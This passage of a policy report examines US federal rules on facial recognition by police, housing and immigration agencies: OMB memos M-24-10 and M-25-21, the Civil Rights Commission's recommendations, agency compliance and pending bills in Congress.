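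She named seven people, almost all of them Black, whom state or local police had wrongly arrested after a false match. That count dates from the first half of 2024 and was a minimum even then, because police rarely disclose searches and a suspect may never learn of one. No one can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many arrests followed a face search.

The federal government influences local police mainly through funding. Police who spend the Justice Department's Byrne grants on face recognition must have policies that ensure "appropriate and responsible" use and protect civil rights, and must show those policies to the department on request. Nourse objected that this leaves police vast leeway. She wanted grant conditions like those in the Detroit settlement. Such conditions would affect many more arrests than any policy for the FBI.

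### Policies at Justice and Housing

The Justice Department adopted an interim policy in December 2023. It forbids staff to treat a match as a positive identification or as the sole basis for an arrest, requires training, and bars searches based only on activity protected by the First Amendment. But by July 2024 the department had neither finalised nor published the policy. Outsiders had only a summary of the rules and no search data to check whether agents followed them.

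HUD had done less. It said in 2020 that it would start asking housing agencies whether they planned to use face recognition with new security equipment, but in 2024 it kept no list of those that did. *The Washington Post* found in 2023 that 11 of 41 housing authorities that had bought cameras with HUD grants had systems with face recognition tools, and six intended to use them.

A HUD spokesperson told the newspaper that the department had never intended its safety grants to help punish tenants for breaking their leases, but that such use did not violate the grant terms. HUD banned new purchases under one grant programme in 2023, and in 2024 it told the Commission that it was considering limits in others. Ewert wanted HUD to include a ban in all its contracts with housing providers, regardless of who paid for the equipment. The Commission asked HUD only to update its grant materials.

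### Homeland Security's directive and the airport audit

Of the three departments, Homeland Security had the most detailed policy, its 2023 Directive 026-11. The directive required tests, and a January 2025 report on them put the accuracy of the department's identity checks at some airports above 99%, according to Nextgov. The department told the Commission that a match could not be the sole basis for enforcement action, and that trained face examiners reviewed possible identifications before any such action.

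By 2025 it was unclear whether the directive still applied. According to EPIC, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, recommended that the department either confirm that the directive was in force or promptly adopt a similar policy. They also found that the department's privacy chief had not carried out the review of the TSA's face matching that the directive required.

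A separate audit dealt with passengers' data. According to a letter from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025), Senator Jeff Merkley asked in November 2024 for a review of the TSA's legal authority to use facial recognition and the technology's effects on privacy. The office then opened the audit, which *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology* (Bielby, 2025) reported in February 2025.

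In September 2026, the inspector general published a summary that identified a "significant weakness" in the technology's ability to protect passengers' data, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The detailed findings are classified, so a traveller deciding whether to accept a scan can learn that the weakness exists but not how serious it is. High accuracy does not solve this problem, because a system can identify people correctly and still protect their data badly.

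### Mobile Fortify

Airport rules do not transfer easily to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph people they meet and search several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), which opposes the practice, reports that agents used the app in Minnesota in 2026 during a large enforcement campaign. It says agents collected information before they knew anyone's immigration status, also recorded U.S. citizens, and targeted people at protests and people who were watching the operations.

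Notice works at a checkpoint because people can read a sign before they reach the camera. On a street, people may have no notice until they see an agent's phone pointed at them. Bystanders whom an agent photographs from a distance may not know about the photograph, so they would have no chance to refuse it. An opt-out would mean little unless a person could refuse the photograph and show a document instead, without the refusal counting as grounds for suspicion.

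Under the 2023 rules, an agent who gets a match has to wait for a trained examiner to review it before taking enforcement action. If those rules no longer apply, the agent may be the only reviewer, working in a hurry and already knowing the software's answer. In the experiments, people were more likely to follow the algorithm under those conditions.

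## OMB memo M-24-10, its replacement and action by Congress

When the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published its recommendations in September 2024, federal agencies were already required to do many of the same things. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the President's behalf, had set these requirements in memo M-24-10, which its director, Shalanda Young, issued on 28 March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024).

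### What M-24-10 required

The memo carried out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on the safe development and use of AI, and cited two statutes. It required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. An agency could argue that a face match is only a lead and so never the principal basis for anything. Young made that argument harder with a list of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting if they would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Several involved facial recognition:

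- identifying suspects or matching faces in law enforcement
- using biometrics to decide who may cross the border
- one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces
- monitoring tenants in public housing

The list did not include one-to-one checks of domestic air passengers, although the general definition covered access to transportation. A Chief AI Officer could exempt a listed system after a documented risk assessment.

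From 1 December 2024, agencies could use a rights-impacting system only if they followed the minimum practices. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in conditions close to real use, and have the results reviewed by officials who had not helped develop the system. They had to repeat the real-world test at least once a year and after any significant change. Operators needed regular training on the specific product, including on automation bias. Agencies also had to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

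An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system until it complied. It also had to stop if the risks to rights remained unacceptable after mitigation, or if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

### Exclusions and waivers

The memo did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices. Other agencies could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI in criminal investigations, and they could delay telling a suspect about its use, for example until shortly before trial.

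The opt-out rule affected airports more than police. The TSA had given OMB examples of how it let passengers decline face scans. A TSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (2024) that the memo, "if anything", codified that approach for other agencies.

The ACLU objected that exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information could undermine the memo, and that it did not restrain state agencies even when they received federal money. Young had only encouraged federal agencies to consider the practices when setting grant criteria.

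Waivers were another concern because a Chief AI Officer could grant them without OMB's approval and was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allowed.

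Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that waivers could let some of the most problematic uses of facial recognition continue, because agencies could call them "mission critical" or claim exemptions for law enforcement and national security. She wanted OMB to define more clearly when a waiver was justified. The Commission held its briefing before the final memo came out, so she may have been referring to the draft. But the draft also allowed waivers for critical operations, according to Axios' *Concerns mount over AI-powered surveillance tech* (2024), and the final version kept them.

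### How the recommendations compare

| Subject | M-24-10 | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing | Before use, then at least yearly | At least "bi-annually", with public results |
| Independent evaluation | By officials of the agency who did not develop the system | By outside experts, or under a protocol they wrote |
| Notice | Public inventory entry; notice of adverse decisions | Public use policy; disclosure to suspects, lawyers and judges |
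| Human review and appeal | Human review of contested decisions, where practicable | A match as only part of the basis for arrest; a right to sue |
| Training | Regular, and specific to the product | National standards for people who review matches |
| Community consultation | Required for rights-impacting AI | Recommended for rights-impacting FRT |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, but not in criminal investigations | "In appropriate settings" |
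| Stopping use | Required if the system does not comply or its risks remain too high | No explicit duty |

The Commission took part of its advice almost word for word from M-24-10, including the instructions to assess disparities between groups and mitigate those that lead to unlawful discrimination. It left out the memo's next instruction, which is to stop using the AI for decisions if mitigation fails. The omission made little difference while M-24-10 was in force, but an agency following only the recommendations has no instructions for dealing with a system that keeps failing its tests.

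In other respects the Commission asked for more than M-24-10 required. The memo did not require agencies to publish their test results or to tell a defendant's lawyer which product police had used. Its practices did not bind local police or housing agencies that received federal grants. It also created no rights for the public, so a person harmed when an agency ignored the memo could not claim damages under it.

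A companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18, came closer to the Commission's recommendations for vendors. M-24-10 had only encouraged agencies to ask vendors for evidence that their biometric systems were accurate. According to ID Tech Wire's *OMB guidance on AI procurement stresses need to avoid bias, vendor lock-in*, M-24-18 required vendors to supply it. Agencies also had to ensure that systems were "sufficiently accurate" across demographic groups and that developers had not trained them on unlawfully collected biometric data.

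ID Tech Wire reported that M-24-18 suggested using NIST to evaluate facial recognition, but Mondaq's *White House Guidance on AI/Facial Recognition Technology Acquisitions* described testing by federal scientists as a condition of purchase. Mandatory testing would have closed a gap the Commission had criticised, which let agencies buy products that NIST had never evaluated.

### The replacement memos

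President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order that directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of "global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory* reported that thirteen organisations, including EPIC, asked the administration to keep agencies' public AI inventories. Homeland Security's 2024 inventory listed 18 rights-impacting uses of facial recognition.

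On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It also replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22. The minimum practices in M-24-10 had been mandatory for only four months. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", according to the White House (2025).

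M-25-21 kept the annual inventories and much of the old structure. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance or stop using the system. They still had to:

- test a system before deployment and assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who had not developed it
- monitor the system and train its operators
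- ensure human oversight
- offer human review and appeal when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

The new memo dropped the general right to opt out and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. It also dropped the explicit instruction to test for differences between demographic groups, although agencies still had to look for possible violations of civil rights law and plan how to mitigate discrimination. It replaced the duty to consult affected communities with an option to submit feedback. These were among the parts of M-24-10 closest to the Commission's recommendations, so people subject to facial recognition lost more protection than the memos' overall similarity suggests.

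Two other changes made it easier to avoid the minimum practices. Face matching by law enforcement remained on the list of presumed uses, but the presumption now covered only AI used as a "principal basis" for a decision. The new memo dropped the phrase "significantly influence", which strengthened the argument that a match used only as a lead is not covered. It also exempted pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certified them.

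M-25-21 allowed waivers on the same grounds as M-24-10. It also still required agencies to stop using AI when proper mitigation was impossible. The Commission had left this requirement out of its recommendations.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to complete the required steps for high-impact AI. Two months earlier, the Justice Department's inventory listed 50 uses of AI at the FBI, up from 19 in 2024. Nine, including facial recognition, were high-impact and already in operation. None of the nine had completed the required steps, according to an outside analysis cited in Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. The FBI had also started five projects to generate leads from suggested face matches and other data, four of which were already operational.

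FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that neither Justice nor Homeland Security had posted an updated inventory after the deadline passed. Homeland Security was still using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app for immigration agents that it classed as high-impact. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. But agencies had known of broadly similar requirements since March 2024, so the shutdown explains only part of the delay. Other departments met the deadline, including Veterans Affairs, which filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses.

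The agencies' published records contained almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. As MacCleery predicted, agencies found ways around the practices, but by 2026 they were using reclassification and pilot status more than waivers.

Homeland Security finally posted an update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department had filled in most of the missing information for its high-impact uses, but it had also decided that some systems were not high-impact after all. One of these was the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use with facial recognition to detect visa fraud. The department reasoned that the results were not a principal basis for any decision.

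Customs and Border Protection gave no reason when it made the same change for a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the details of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status. The reader does not recognise faces, but an agency could exempt a facial recognition tool in the same way.

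Assessments of DHS's transparency differ. The GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued in October that the department had not met even the administration's minimal standards. Even a complete inventory can reveal little about performance, because M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish error rates. The Commission's proposal to make test results public would provide that information.

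### What the Commission asked of Congress

A President can replace an OMB memo without a vote in Congress, as happened with M-24-10 in 2025. A statute would be harder to undo. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights proposed one whose main parts are a mandate for NIST, a training condition on federal funds, and a right to damages.

NIST would have to evaluate police algorithms by demographic group, write a test protocol and "require" regular tests of systems in use. The last duty would make NIST, a measurement laboratory with a voluntary programme, more like a regulator. Congress could instead require the tests itself and leave NIST to design them.

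The text lists the condition tying federal funds to national training standards among NIST's tasks, which is a drafting flaw. The Commission's covering letter assigns the condition to Congress, which makes more sense because Congress controls the spending and NIST does not run the police and housing grants at issue.

It is also unclear who would write the standards. The Commission assigned them to Chief AI Officers, but each agency has its own officer, so agencies could end up with different standards instead of one national standard. The National Academies had proposed a joint working group of the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set requirements for training and certification, which would be one way to get a single standard.

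The right to damages would cover people harmed by "misuse or abuse" of facial recognition. The Commission did not specify whether the officer, the agency or the vendor would pay. It is also unclear whether someone could claim damages when an officer followed every rule but made an honest mistake, as may happen in many false matches. Congress would have to settle both points and decide which violations give a right to sue.

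Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets people sue companies, and litigation under it led Clearview AI to stop selling its face searches to private companies. A similar federal right to sue would be of little use to people who never learn that police searched their face, so collecting damages would depend on the Commission's disclosure rules.

### Whether to ban the technology

Those who wanted to suspend or ban facial recognition while its potential harms had not been quantified included EPIC, Fight for the Future, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and a witness from the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. In their view, the government should have to show that the technology is safe before using it on the public. Some cities had already acted, including San Francisco, which barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019.

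Armando Aguilar, the assistant police chief in Miami, replied that police and the public could write responsible rules together. He also asked, "if not FRT (or AI, more broadly), then what?" He argued that the technology let police solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved and focus on the people driving violence rather than on whole neighbourhoods.

Miami's rules support his first point. The department consulted privacy advocates and held virtual town hall meetings. It treats a match like an anonymous tip, does not scan crowds live, and tells defence lawyers when it has used the software. But it adopted these rules voluntarily, and other departments can choose weaker ones. His second point is hard to assess without figures for how many crimes the searches solved and how many innocent people they implicated.

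A ban that lasts until someone has measured the harm could be permanent for police searches, because police often cannot establish whether a match was right. That is a weakness if the aim is a temporary pause, but not to people who want a permanent ban or who fear accurate surveillance more than mistakes.

Congress could also restrict particular uses. Representative Ted Lieu's Facial Recognition Act of 2023 would have required police to get a warrant based on probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony. This requirement would suit a search for a known fugitive. It is harder to apply to an unidentified face on a security camera, because police search such images to find out whom to suspect. A court could perhaps still issue a warrant that describes the person in the image.

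### Bills in Congress

Lieu's bill and the Traveler Privacy Protection Act both expired with the previous Congress in January 2025. The second bill would have ended the TSA's facial recognition programme unless Congress explicitly authorised it. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had said that bill threatened national security because it could help people with malicious intent enter the air travel system.

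The bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly restrict facial recognition and do not set up the testing and training that the Commission wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes two of them:

- H.R. 3060, the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, defines the technology broadly enough to include software that infers emotions or associations from a face. An earlier version would have banned facial recognition in most federally funded public housing and made HUD report to Congress on its use there.
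- H.R. 3782 would stop the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity. This would affect airport checks, but may leave investigative searches alone.

A third bill, from Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert, would require warrants for many kinds of government searches, including biometric ones, according to Biometric Update.

In September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a broader moratorium, under which federal biometric systems would need explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would end the situation the Commission described in 2024, in which agencies used facial recognition although no law expressly allowed it. The bill would go further than the Commission's recommendations, but it could also help achieve them, since Congress could make testing, training and a right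 to damages conditions of any authorisation.

None of these four bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
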